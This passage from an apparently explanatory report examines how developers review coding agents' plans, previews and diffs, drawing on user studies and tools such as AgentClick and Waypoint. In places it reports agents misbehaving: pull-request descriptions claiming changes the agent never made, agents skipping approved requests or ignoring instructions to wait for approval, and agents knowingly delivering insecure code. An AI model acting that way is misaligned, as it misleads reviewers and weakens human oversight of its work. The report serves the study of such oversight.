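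Simon Willison points out in *Writing code is cheap now* that many engineering habits developed because code was expensive to produce. If an agent can rebuild a feature in minutes, the case for careful planning is weaker because catching a misunderstanding early saves less time. Suppose that reading a plan takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of misunderstandings, each of which would otherwise waste 60 minutes. By the earlier formula, reading plans saves time overall if more than 14% of them contain a misunderstanding. If faster rebuilding reduces the wasted time to 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 42%. But developers' time hasn't become cheaper, and somebody still has to read the diff to discover that it is wrong.

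The case for early review also depends on three assumptions: people can tell sound plans from flawed ones, the plan they prefer is the one that works better, and the agent does what they approved.

### Three errors in a plan to delete old records

Suppose the university in the enrollment example wants to delete the enrollment records of students who left more than seven years ago and keep a copy in an archive. The agent proposes this plan:

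1. Find all students who left more than seven years ago.
2. Delete their enrollment records.
3. Copy the deleted records to the archive.
4. Test the job on a sample database.
5. Schedule the job to run every night.

Steps 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so nothing is left to copy when the job reaches step 3. A careful reader of the plan can see this, but a skimmer may notice only that everything they expected is there.

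The plan also has a problem that the developer can't find by rereading it. The finance office needs the records of former students who still owe fees, but this rule appears only in the office's handbook, which the agent never opened. Someone from that office would object immediately. If the agent had listed its assumptions, as some newer tools require, and included "no other office needs these records", the developer might have thought to ask whether that was true.

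Suppose the developer corrects both errors and approves the plan. While writing the code, the agent reverses a comparison, so the job selects students who left *less* than seven years ago. The plan was right, so reviewing it could not have prevented this. The test in step 4 might catch the mistake if the agent runs it and the sample data include recent leavers. Once the job has run on the real database, undoing the code change won't restore the records, but the university can recover them from the archive because the archive step was moved.

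### Telling sound plans from flawed ones

Approval rates, such as the 82% for HULA's plans at Atlassian, don't measure whether people notice such errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) used plans with known flaws. They recruited 347 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. They analyzed the results of 248, after excluding people who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model, and the banks and airlines were simulated.

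The experiment had four groups of participants. Two groups received the agent's plan as it was, and two could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. The agent then worked automatically in one group of each pair, while participants in the other approved or corrected each action. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and they earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

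Three of the original plans were flawed and three were sound. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions:

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | A last step that fits none of the agent's tools | 90% | 44% |
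| Weekday alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. In the two groups that couldn't edit, combined, people trusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust was no evidence that a plan was sound. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' plausibility, since even the flawed ones were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

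The flaws were somewhat artificial, however. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it carried out only the first of the two currency exchanges. A tutorial had explained this, but the plan looks complete to anyone who has forgotten the rule. The credit card plan also worked 78% of the time despite its flaw, so people who trusted it were not as wrong as the scoring implies.

The trip to Japan resembles the reversed comparison in the deletion example. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, so most people still missed the mistake or failed to fix it. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 sound plans led to a wrong result. Nearly all of these failed because the agent filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action.

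Editing the plans improved results on one task but worsened them on others. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some separated the two currency exchanges, which raised the share of correct results from zero to 10% with automatic execution and 13% with step-by-step approval. But edits damaged the alarm plan, and its share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% with automatic execution and from 89% to 82% with step-by-step approval.

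The sound plans already had the highest possible quality rating, so edits could only leave the rating unchanged or lower it. How much harm editing does therefore depends on how many plans are sound to begin with. If every plan were like one of these two and the agent worked automatically, editing would improve results on average only if more than two thirds of the plans had the currency plan's flaw. This is a rough estimate from two tasks, but it suggests that people's edits become more likely to do harm as agents get better at planning.

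People who could edit the plans found the work more demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans. They were no better at judging the plans. In all four groups, participants' trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

These participants were not experts checking plans for their own systems, and a developer who knows the code would probably notice more. Current agents also write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so reviewers will see fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to find.

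### Choosing between two plans

A reviewer who misses flaws might still be able to tell which of two plans will work better. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 300 multi-step math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. The 126 participants picked the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes to follow it, with a calculator for math or a search tool for trivia.

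Comparing average scores would be misleading, because one plan might happen to go to better solvers. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the questions together:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes with skill. A person whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The full model also includes how long people took when they answered correctly. For each question, the plan with the lower β counts as more helpful.

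The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions. With about 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so neither result is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Noise may be part of the reason. On average, only about seven people used each plan, so the researchers will sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pushes the agreement toward 50%. But people were also generally about as fast and accurate with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, and that comparison doesn't depend on the labels.

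In plan mode, the agent carries out the plan, so people need to pick the plan that helps the agent. Balepur and colleagues also gave the plans to an agent running on GPT-4o. People preferred the plan that worked better for the agent on 55% of the math questions and 49% of the trivia questions.

People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features mostly didn't predict which plans helped, although trivia plans with fewer steps worked better.

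Balepur and colleagues also examined all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets in each game, and people had to work out how many three-point baskets she averages per game. One plan works with totals for all 15 games, and the other starts by finding the points per game. Both lead to the right answer, 3. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second.

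The first plan had no mistakes for a reviewer to find. In a sample of 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, both people and the agent mostly failed by carrying out a correct step badly. So a correct plan can still be a poor choice because its steps are easy to get wrong.

Choosing between two usable plans is different from rejecting a bad one, and a developer may know more about a codebase than a trivia player knows about the next question. Still, a developer's preference for a plan is weak evidence that it will work better, unless the developer can give a reason based on the system.

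### Whether the agent follows the plan

A good plan helps only if it influences what the agent does. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs. (*WAYPOINT* cites an earlier version with 16,991 runs.) The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. Liu and colleagues ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations that removed, added, reordered or repeated phases.

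They measured how closely each run followed its plan with a score from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share it carried out in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when it does things outside the plan. If the phases are the five steps of the corrected deletion plan and the agent skips only the test, coverage and order are both 4/5 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is 0.86. If the agent reversed the comparison in step 1, it would delete the wrong records without lowering its score, because it would still have carried out the step.

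All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, even though they often skipped phases or changed the order. Overall, a plan with a phase missing did more harm than having no plan. Two of the models wrote a test to reproduce the bug more consistently when they had no plan than when their plan left out that phase. The incomplete plan seems to have discouraged them from doing something useful that they would otherwise have done. (One model, DeepSeek-R1, did especially badly with incomplete plans, partly because it kept formatting its commands incorrectly.)

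Deleting steps from a plan can lead to worse results. A developer who deletes "test the job" because it seems obvious may get less testing than with no plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, people used the editing buttons most often to delete steps, ahead of adding and splitting them. Adding steps can also lead to worse results. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and end, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it.

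Departing from the plan was not always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. For two of the models, successful runs had significantly higher compliance with the plan, but the other two showed no clear relationship. Each model also fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan, after allowing for chance differences between runs. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect test and then waste effort trying to pass it.

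*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that agents drifted in 86% of ordinary runs on one set of programming tasks and 78% on another. The study counts going back and forth between actions as drift, as well as violating the plan, and some of the unplanned work in successful runs looked productive. A departure from the plan therefore gives a reviewer reason to check what the agent did, but not to assume that the result is worse.

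All four models fixed more bugs when they were reminded of the plan every five steps. This fits the idea that an agent loses track of its plan as file contents and error messages pile up. But only one model clearly followed the plan more closely, so the reminders may have helped in some other way.

The plans in Liu and colleagues' study were general instructions for fixing bugs rather than proposals for a particular change, and nobody had approved them. Felder and colleagues provide more direct evidence from newer agents. They traced 51 requests that the reviewing developers had made and that the approved plans included. The agents carried out 42 of them, and the other nine were missing or incomplete in the finished work.

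The developer in the deletion example therefore can't rely on the approved plan to protect the records of students who owe fees. It would be more reliable to test the job on three invented students: one who left eight years ago, one who left six years ago, and one who left eight years ago and still owes fees. The job should delete only the first student's records. This test would catch the reversed comparison and a missing exception for fees. The developer can write down the three cases while reading the plan, before the agent writes any code.

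## How interactive previews and proposals are built

The developer in the deletion example has to read the plan to think of those three students. Some toolmakers try to make reading more likely by turning the plan or the finished work into an interactive preview. Others have the agent submit proposals, which are actions or changes it carries out only after a person accepts them. Many current tools do both.

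### Web pages instead of long text files

Coding agents usually write their plans in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses a few symbols for headings, lists and code. In Anthropic's *Using Claude Code: The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML* (2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team writes that he tends not to read Markdown files of more than 100 lines and can't get anyone else at the company to read them. He now asks for HTML, the format of web pages, for almost everything.

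His requests are short. For a plan, he asks for a page with mockups of the interface, a diagram of how data moves through the program, and the code he might want to check. For a pull request, he asks for the actual diff with notes in the margin and colors that show how serious each finding is. When he doesn't yet know what he wants, Claude lays out six designs side by side and labels each with its tradeoff. If something is hard to put into words, such as the feel of an animation, the page has sliders. *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, a gallery that accompanies the essay, contains twenty such pages.

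The reviewer's decisions also have to get back to the agent, so Shihipar ends his editing pages with an export button. In one example, Claude helps him prioritize 30 tasks by putting each on a card and sorting the cards by its best guess into four columns, from "Now" to "Cut". He drags any misplaced cards to the right column, then clicks a button that copies the result as text to paste into Claude Code. He also gives his planning pages to the agent that writes the code and to the one that checks it.

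Shihipar describes his own experience and offers no controlled test. He had noticed that he was reading plans less closely, and he says that with HTML he feels "more in the loop now than I ever did before". He doesn't say whether he catches more errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a better display didn't help people catch more wrong answers, but they felt surer of the ones they accepted. Shihipar's employer also sells the tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that these pages use.

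The closest thing to an example of a caught error comes from the interview *Thariq Shihipar on Replacing Markdown with HTML for AI-Powered Development* (Vo, 2026). Claude had planned a program that turns spreadsheets into charts, with rules for which type of data gets which chart. Shihipar changed some rules that seemed arbitrary to him. He might have noticed them in a text file too, if he had read it. Vo thinks rich pages keep people engaged long enough to catch mistakes, but warns that a beautiful interface can make weak thinking easier to overlook.

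Since June 2026, Claude Code has offered much of this as a built-in feature called artifacts. An artifact is a web page that Claude publishes from a working session to a private address and updates as the work continues. According to Anthropic, it can contain annotated diffs, side-by-side alternatives, sliders and an export button. Colleagues in the same organization can comment on the page, and anyone with editing rights can send a comment to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* describes an engineer who has Claude investigate an outage before the morning meeting. Claude publishes a timeline, the suspect changes and a chart of the error rate, so the team can examine the same page.

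### What a richer page costs

HTML takes more tokens than Markdown to convey the same content. In *Using Claude Code*, a response to Shihipar's essay, Willison (2026) explains that this mattered a great deal when GPT-4 had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and that the essay led him to reconsider. Shihipar says the extra tokens are hardly noticeable now that a model can take in a million. The page now fits within the limit, but the extra tokens still cost money. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *HTML is the new Markdown*, only about 1% of the tokens Shihipar generates go into production code, so nearly all of his bill is for plans, reports and other material around the code. Anthropic's documentation suggests leaving out interactive features that a page doesn't need.

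The extra time HTML takes to generate may matter more than the extra tokens. Shihipar has estimated that an HTML page takes two to four times as long to generate as Markdown. In the earlier example of a plan that takes 5 minutes to read, reading is worthwhile if more than 14% of plans contain a misunderstanding. If the agent needs 2 minutes to write the plan in Markdown, HTML adds 2 to 6 minutes. For a developer who waits, this raises the threshold to between 19% and 31%, unless the page is also quicker to read. A developer who does something else meanwhile loses much less time.

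Web pages are also harder to edit by hand. The enrollment developer could type "no percentage for courses without seats" on a new line of a Markdown plan, but in HTML would have to find the right place for it in the layout code. This hardly bothers Shihipar, who had already stopped editing plans himself and asks Claude to do it. When a change would be tedious to explain in chat, he has Claude build a small editor for that one decision. For the chart rules, Claude made a page with text fields, menus, and buttons to add or remove rules, and the page exported the result as Markdown. Building an editor makes sense for a long list of rules, but it is a slow way to add one line.

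InfoQ's *HTML Increasingly Better Than Markdown at Keeping Humans Engaged in Agentic Loops* (2026) reports two further objections from developers. The first is that edits to an HTML file are hard to review because the diff mixes content changes with layout changes. A team can avoid this by keeping the plan in Markdown and generating the page from it, but someone then has to make sure the two still match. The second is that a page can contain unsafe code. Anthropic limits this risk by letting artifacts load code from only five outside sites.

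### How AgentClick makes an agent wait

Shihipar has to ask for a page each time he wants one. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, describe a system that makes review part of the agent's routine. It works with agents that run in a terminal, a text-only window where reasoning, logs and requests for approval all scroll past in one stream. A review goes through these steps:

1. The agent reaches a step with consequences, such as sending an email or running code. It submits a proposal to a small server on the same computer and waits.
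2. The server opens a review session and displays the proposal in the user's browser, in a view that suits the type of work.
3. The user approves the proposal, edits it, deletes parts of it, adds conditions, or asks the agent to rewrite a passage.
4. The server returns the result to the agent, which takes the changes into account and continues.

For an email, the browser displays the inbox and the draft reply, and the user can rewrite or delete individual paragraphs before letting the agent send it. A plan appears as a row of cards, one for each step, labeled by the type of step, such as running code or editing files. The user can reword, reorder or remove the steps. For code, the view shows the proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and the diff. Users can approve some parts of the diff, send others back, and open a whole file to see a change in context.

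AgentClick also has a view for the agent's memory. When a session gets too long for the model, the agent replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit something the user needs. In this view, the user can correct the summary before the agent saves it. Another view shows the agent's trace and highlights failed attempts.

The main example is a plan to train ResNet-18, an image-recognition neural network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In the terminal, Claude Code asked which of two programming frameworks to use before the user could see the later steps. AgentClick displayed the whole plan as cards, from choosing the framework to the final evaluation. On one card, the user asked the agent to save the model after every 10 passes through the training data and also keep the most accurate version. On another, the user asked it to keep the graphics processor at least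 90% busy. The agent then carried out the plan with both conditions.

This walkthrough shows how a reviewer can add a requirement where it applies. It doesn't show a reviewer catching an error, because the plan had no known flaw and the user already wanted both conditions. In the other two walkthroughs, a user asks for a lighter tone with emoji in an email, and someone edits and approves a draft from a phone. Zhuang and colleagues describe the walkthroughs as illustrations, not a controlled user study. They are evidence that the system works, but not that people review better with it.

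In the email example, AgentClick saved the user's reason for the change, and the agent used emoji in its next reply without being told to. This saves effort if the next email goes to a friend, but it is a risk if the email goes to the finance office, because the user has to notice that the agent has turned an earlier correction into a rule.

AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions that tell it when to submit a proposal and how to read the answer. It is easy to add to any agent that can follow them, and Zhuang and colleagues didn't have to change the agents' code. But the agent waits for an answer only if it follows the instructions, and agents often don't. Claude Code's developer kit is stricter. According to Anthropic, the program itself pauses the agent until the application returns an answer, except for actions that a rule already allows.

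### Previews that run the product

A running preview lets the reviewer watch a program work instead of only reading a plan or diff that describes what it should do. In the Claude desktop app, Claude can start the program under development and open it in a browser pane. By default, it checks its work there after every edit by taking screenshots, clicking and filling in forms, and fixes the problems it finds. According to Anthropic, the developer can use the same program in that pane and comment on single lines in a separate diff view.

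OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar arrangement. The user turns on annotation mode, selects part of the page, writes a comment such as "this button overflows on mobile", and checks the updated page after the agent has addressed the comment. For Codex, OpenAI's *In-app browser* recommends looking at the page alongside the diff and keeping each task small enough to review in one pass.

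Other tools supply a record of the program running. Cursor gives each of its cloud agents a virtual computer. The agent starts the program, tries it out, and attaches screenshots, videos and logs to the pull request. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* presents the recordings as a way to check the work "before diving into the diff". But in a forum post, *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, one user complains that the agents mostly attach broken video files. Cursor's *Capabilities* says reviewers can also take over the agent's virtual desktop and try the program themselves.

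Google's Antigravity gives users something to comment on at every stage. In the small to-do app example in Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent writes a plan, then a task list, then the code, and ends with a "walkthrough" that may include a recording of the agent testing the app. Users can comment on the recording itself, for instance to ask for an orange theme instead of a blue one. Google says such material lets people verify the agent's logic "at a glance". The tutorial also notes that users can accept all the code changes "without looking into details", so these previews don't prevent blind acceptance.

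A recording and a live preview give the reviewer different chances to find a bug. In a recording of the enrollment feature, the agent would probably open a course with 30 seats and 24 students, the label would correctly read 80%, and the reviewer would see a working feature. In a live preview, the reviewer could open a course that has no seats yet and watch the page fail, but only if they thought to try it. OpenAI advises Codex users to name the state they care about, "such as loading, empty, error, or success". This could help, because someone who goes through that list may well ask what an empty course looks like.

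### What the screen leaves out

A program can look right and still be unsafe. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on realistic programming tasks and found that over 70% of the code that worked correctly contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Agents have improved since then, but a reviewer who tries a login page and sees it work still learns almost nothing about whether it is secure, because a page with a security hole looks exactly like one without.

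An agent's trace sometimes contains a warning that doesn't appear in the finished app. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined the traces of 434 runs. In 90 of them, the agent acknowledged the security risk and still delivered insecure code. A reviewer who had only a recording of the finished app would miss these remarks. A preview could show them at the top of the page, provided that the tool searches the trace for them rather than relying on the agent to repeat them.

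Work that has no screen can still have a useful preview. The nightly job in the deletion example runs in the background, but the developer could ask for a page listing the records it would delete tonight. With the comparison reversed, the list would be full of students who left in the last few years, and anyone who looked at the dates would see the mistake. Most people would find it faster there than in the code. The page would not show that some former students still owe fees unless someone had thought to include a fees column.

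### Five functions of a preview

These designs combine several functions, and each affects the review in its own way.

| Function | Example | How it is meant to help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reading cost | Tabs and diagrams instead of 1,000 lines of text | Reading takes less time, so more people do it | The page omits the part with the error |
| Showing consequences | A running app, or a list of records a job would delete | People can spot an error without following the code | The error has no visible effect |
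| Directing attention | Findings colored by severity | People spend their time on the risky parts | The error is somewhere else |
| Allowing local correction | A plan step that the reviewer can rewrite | Objecting takes less effort | The edit makes a sound plan worse |
| Asking for a choice | Three layouts side by side | People have to compare before they answer | Every option contains the same error |

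A page like Shihipar's can have all five functions at once, so if reviewers caught more errors with it, that result wouldn't show which function had helped. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments that compare particular designs, such as notes beside the code and a chat panel, and that record whether reviewers actively verify the AI's output as well as which design they prefer. Felder and colleagues have run this kind of test on editable plans with Waypoint, and other researchers have tested displays of a program's live values.

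The cost-benefit model suggests that local correction matters most for small flaws. Suppose again that a plan takes 5 minutes to read and that reading catches 60% of flaws. If a flaw would waste 15 minutes and explaining the correction in chat takes 10, each catch saves only 5 minutes. Reading then takes more time than it saves, even if every plan is flawed. If the reviewer can fix the step in one minute, each catch saves 14 minutes, and reading saves time overall when more than about 60% of plans have such a flaw. For a flaw that would waste 300 minutes, the faster correction barely changes the threshold. An email in the wrong tone, AgentClick's example, is the sort of small flaw that people would otherwise let pass.

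Even a comment box reduces this effort. In April 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Ultraplan, which drafts a plan in the cloud and lets the developer comment on individual sections in a browser (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike in a chat, the developer doesn't have to describe which part of the plan they mean.

### When the agent explains its own work

Most previews include an explanation, usually written by the agent that did the work. Like tests an agent writes for its own work, the explanation will probably repeat any misunderstanding of the request.

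Obvious errors in these explanations seem to be fairly rare. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions clearly didn't match the code. The score missed almost half of the mismatches people had found in a test sample, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false. Correcting for both gives roughly 2.4%, though the test sample wasn't random.

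Gong and colleagues sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common problem, at 45%, was a claim about changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes. A reviewer who relies on the description may notice a false claim when they look for the missing code, but nothing in the description prompts them to look for a change it omits.

Teams merged only 28% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote more than half of the mismatched ones. Teams merged 8 of those 234, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers noticed the problem. Some of Copilot's were probably unfinished tasks, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty. For the other four agents, teams merged 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. A wrong description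 often didn't stop a merge, though the code may have been fine in many of these cases.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favorable to the agents. It measured how close descriptions were in meaning to the code changes, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's. But this kind of measure mainly detects whether the two texts are about the same thing. It would rate "Delete the records of students who left more than seven years ago" as very close in meaning to code that deletes the records of students who left *less* than seven years ago.

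An accurate explanation can also emphasize the wrong things. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Kenton Varda, who temporarily banned his team from using AI-written descriptions of code changes. Varda found that they listed details visible in the code and left out the broader framing needed to understand its purpose. Willison had a milder version of this problem when he tried Shihipar's idea. GPT-5.5 produced a good interactive page about a program that exploits a Linux security flaw, but the page explained too much of the surrounding Python code and too little of the exploit. Willison blamed the prompt, which had not asked for a focus on the exploit. A reviewer who doesn't yet understand a change may not know what focus to ask for.

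*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) shows developers a graph of how a change affects the structure of the codebase while they are judging the work or redirecting the agent. It argues that oversight depends more on giving people relevant information at the right time than on showing them more. Such a graph could reveal that a change to the enrollment label also affects the payment system, but it would do little to expose the division by zero, which doesn't change how the parts of the codebase connect.

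A preview is less risky if it puts evidence next to each claim and the agent didn't write that evidence. Shihipar's request for the actual diff with notes in the margin is sound because the reader can compare each note with the code. A program should copy the diff into the page, because if the agent retypes it, the reader is still relying on the agent's account of the change.

### Choosing instead of approving

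A person can answer a yes-or-no prompt without reading it, but a question with several reasonable answers at least requires them to pick one. In Claude Code's developer kit, the agent can ask up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. According to Anthropic, the application can also display a small HTML mockup beside each option and add a field for other answers. For ordinary permission requests, the application can let the user approve an action with changes, such as restricting it to one folder, or reject it and suggest something else.

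A well-chosen question can reveal a case that the reviewer missed. Suppose the agent asks the enrollment developer what to display for a course without seats, and offers "0%", "No seats yet" or no label at all. The developer now knows that such courses exist. But the agent has to think of the case before it can ask. If it overlooked courses without seats, it might offer three attractive designs for the label that all divide by zero when a course has no seats.

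People may also choose badly. Balepur and colleagues found that people's preferences between two plans predicted the more helpful plan barely better than chance. This matters less when the question is what the person wants, such as how to word a label, because then their preference is the right answer. When the question is which design will be faster or more secure, people need evidence beside each option.

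A reviewer in a hurry can still click the first option every time. If the application shuffles the options, this habit shows up in the log, because a reviewer who reads them should not keep choosing the top one.

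## Testing editable plans against ordinary plan mode

After interviewing ten practitioners, Felder and colleagues built Waypoint and compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Waypoint is a Visual Studio Code extension with instructions that tell the agent what to put in a plan, a viewer where the developer can comment on or edit the plan, and instructions for carrying out the plan once the developer accepts it.

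### What a Waypoint plan contains

A Waypoint plan is a Markdown file saved alongside the code, so people and agents can still consult it after the session ends. For the job that deletes old enrollment records, it might include these invented entries:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope, including what the plan leaves out | Delete enrollment records of students who left over seven years ago. Leave grades alone. |
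| What the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach | Read the database code. Had no access to the finance office's handbook. |
| Assumptions | No other office needs these records. |
| Decisions, with reasons and rejected alternatives | Archive the records before deleting them. Rejected: hiding them, because the database would keep growing. |
| Acceptance criteria (conditions the finished work must meet) | The job keeps the record of a student who left six years ago. |
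| Detail for the agent, folded away until someone opens it | The files to edit and the commands to run |

Every assumption is labeled with what supports it: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent has to link it to a test or state what happens if it is false. The assumption about other offices might come with the warning "if this is false, the job removes records that somebody still uses", which gives a reviewer who is skimming a reason to stop.

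The agent also flags decisions that depart from the request or the existing code, or that affect security. For each acceptance criterion, it names the test that will check it and the expected result. If no test can check a criterion, such as how a page looks, the agent leaves it for a person to judge.

Ordinary plans seldom seem to have a separate section for assumptions. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 saved plans. The most common sections covered implementation steps (54 plans), files and locations (46) and testing (40). None of the paper's nine categories was for assumptions or sources the agent hadn't checked. But 66 of the 85 plans came from a single project, and a plan can mention an assumption in a section about something else.

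Before finishing the plan, a Waypoint agent rereads it to look for unstated assumptions. In the enrollment example, it could discover that the plan assumes every course has seats. But the agent may overlook full courses again, and it can report that it lacked access to the finance handbook only if it knows the handbook exists.

### Accepted unless challenged

Assumptions and decisions count as accepted unless the developer rejects them. Felder and colleagues chose this default because they feared that mandatory confirmations would produce the reflexive approval their interviewees had described. A developer could tick ten boxes in a plan without reading them and leave a record that looked like careful review. A rejection is better evidence of attention because developers can continue without rejecting anything.

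The disadvantage is that when a developer doesn't challenge an assumption such as "no other office needs these records", it's unclear whether they considered it and agreed or never scrolled that far. For the experiment, Waypoint logged how long each section was on screen. A future version could use this log to warn developers before they accept assumptions that haven't been on screen, but the log wouldn't show whether they had read the others.

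*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a tool that turns design decisions into yes-or-no questions, stores the answers in a list the developer can edit, and writes tests for each answer. In the paper's example, a developer is building a website for managing a conference, and one question is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Reading it reminds the developer to hide authors' identities from reviewers too. Someone who read the same decision in a long plan might simply have agreed with it. Developers can dismiss a question, and Aporia shows only five at a time because people in pilot tests were overwhelmed by more.

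### One request, from review to code

In Waypoint's viewer, developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove acceptance criteria. When they click "Send back", Waypoint gathers everything from that round into one request and saves a read-only copy of the plan. The agent then revises the plan. Assumptions, decisions and criteria keep their identifiers, so the developer can find them in the new version. The agent starts writing code only after the developer clicks "Accept plan".

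One participant in the experiment, P6, was planning a Trash feature for a bookmark manager. According to the ticket (the written task description), deleted bookmarks should go to the Trash, and automatic cleanup was optional. P6 asked for a 30-day limit and for the page to show the days remaining. The accepted plan included showing the time left before each item's automatic deletion, and the finished page displayed "auto-deletes in N days", based on the 30-day limit.

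If the agent had left out the countdown, tests based on the ticket would still have passed, because the countdown wasn't in the ticket. A reviewer would have needed the accepted plan to know it was missing.

### Sixteen developers, two features

The 16 participants regularly used coding agents and had some experience in software engineering. Fourteen had five years of experience or less, and four were students. All 16 planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew: a Trash, and a way to arrange the bookmarks in a list and pin some to the top. Felder and colleagues took both features from unresolved requests to reduce the risk that an agent would reproduce a solution from its training data.

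Each participant used Waypoint for one feature and ordinary plan mode for the other, with the same agent both times. Eight used Claude Code and eight used Codex, and the order of the features and tools varied. Participants worked on each plan until they thought an agent could implement it reliably without help. They then filled in a questionnaire and took a short quiz, but never saw the resulting code.

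Claude Code users can also edit ordinary plans, according to Anthropic. Even in Waypoint, participants rarely edited plans directly. They made two edits to the text and eight changes to acceptance criteria, but left 56 comments. The experiment therefore mainly tests structured plans with comments.

### More requests about behavior and tests

Review and revision, including the time agents spent revising plans, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode (p = 0.001). Participants asked for 21 rounds of revision with each tool, so rounds took longer on average with Waypoint. Some of the extra time may have gone into learning an unfamiliar tool.

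Felder and colleagues split everything participants wrote into separate requests, so that a chat message with three requests counted the same as three comments. They then sorted the requests by purpose.

| Purpose | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Add tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add required behavior | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent builds it | 6 | 7 |
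| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approve something explicitly | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

Of the 54 requests participants made with ordinary plan mode, 20 were about presentation or managing the agent, compared with 9 of 83 with Waypoint. Participants made 22 more requests about verification and behavior with Waypoint, or one for every seven extra minutes of session time. These requests came a little faster, about every 8 minutes instead of every 10, so the longer sessions don't fully explain the increase.

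However, requesting a test doesn't mean the reviewer caught an error. Waypoint ends each phase of a plan with a checklist, which prompts people to add checks, and some of those checks may have been unnecessary. Review also remained selective, since 7 of the 32 sessions contained no requests.

Chat worked better than the earlier interviews suggested. Participants made 46 requests in ordinary plan mode, excluding instructions about the session itself. The agents included 38 in the plan, answered 6 without changing it and missed 2. With Waypoint, they missed none. Waypoint mainly changed what people asked for, and did little to make agents more responsive, perhaps because they already missed so few requests.

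### More control, similar quiz scores

Participants rated each workflow from 1 to 5. These differences were all statistically significant:

| Statement | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to give feedback on specific parts | 2.86 | 4.71 |
| I felt in control | 3.25 | 4.13 |
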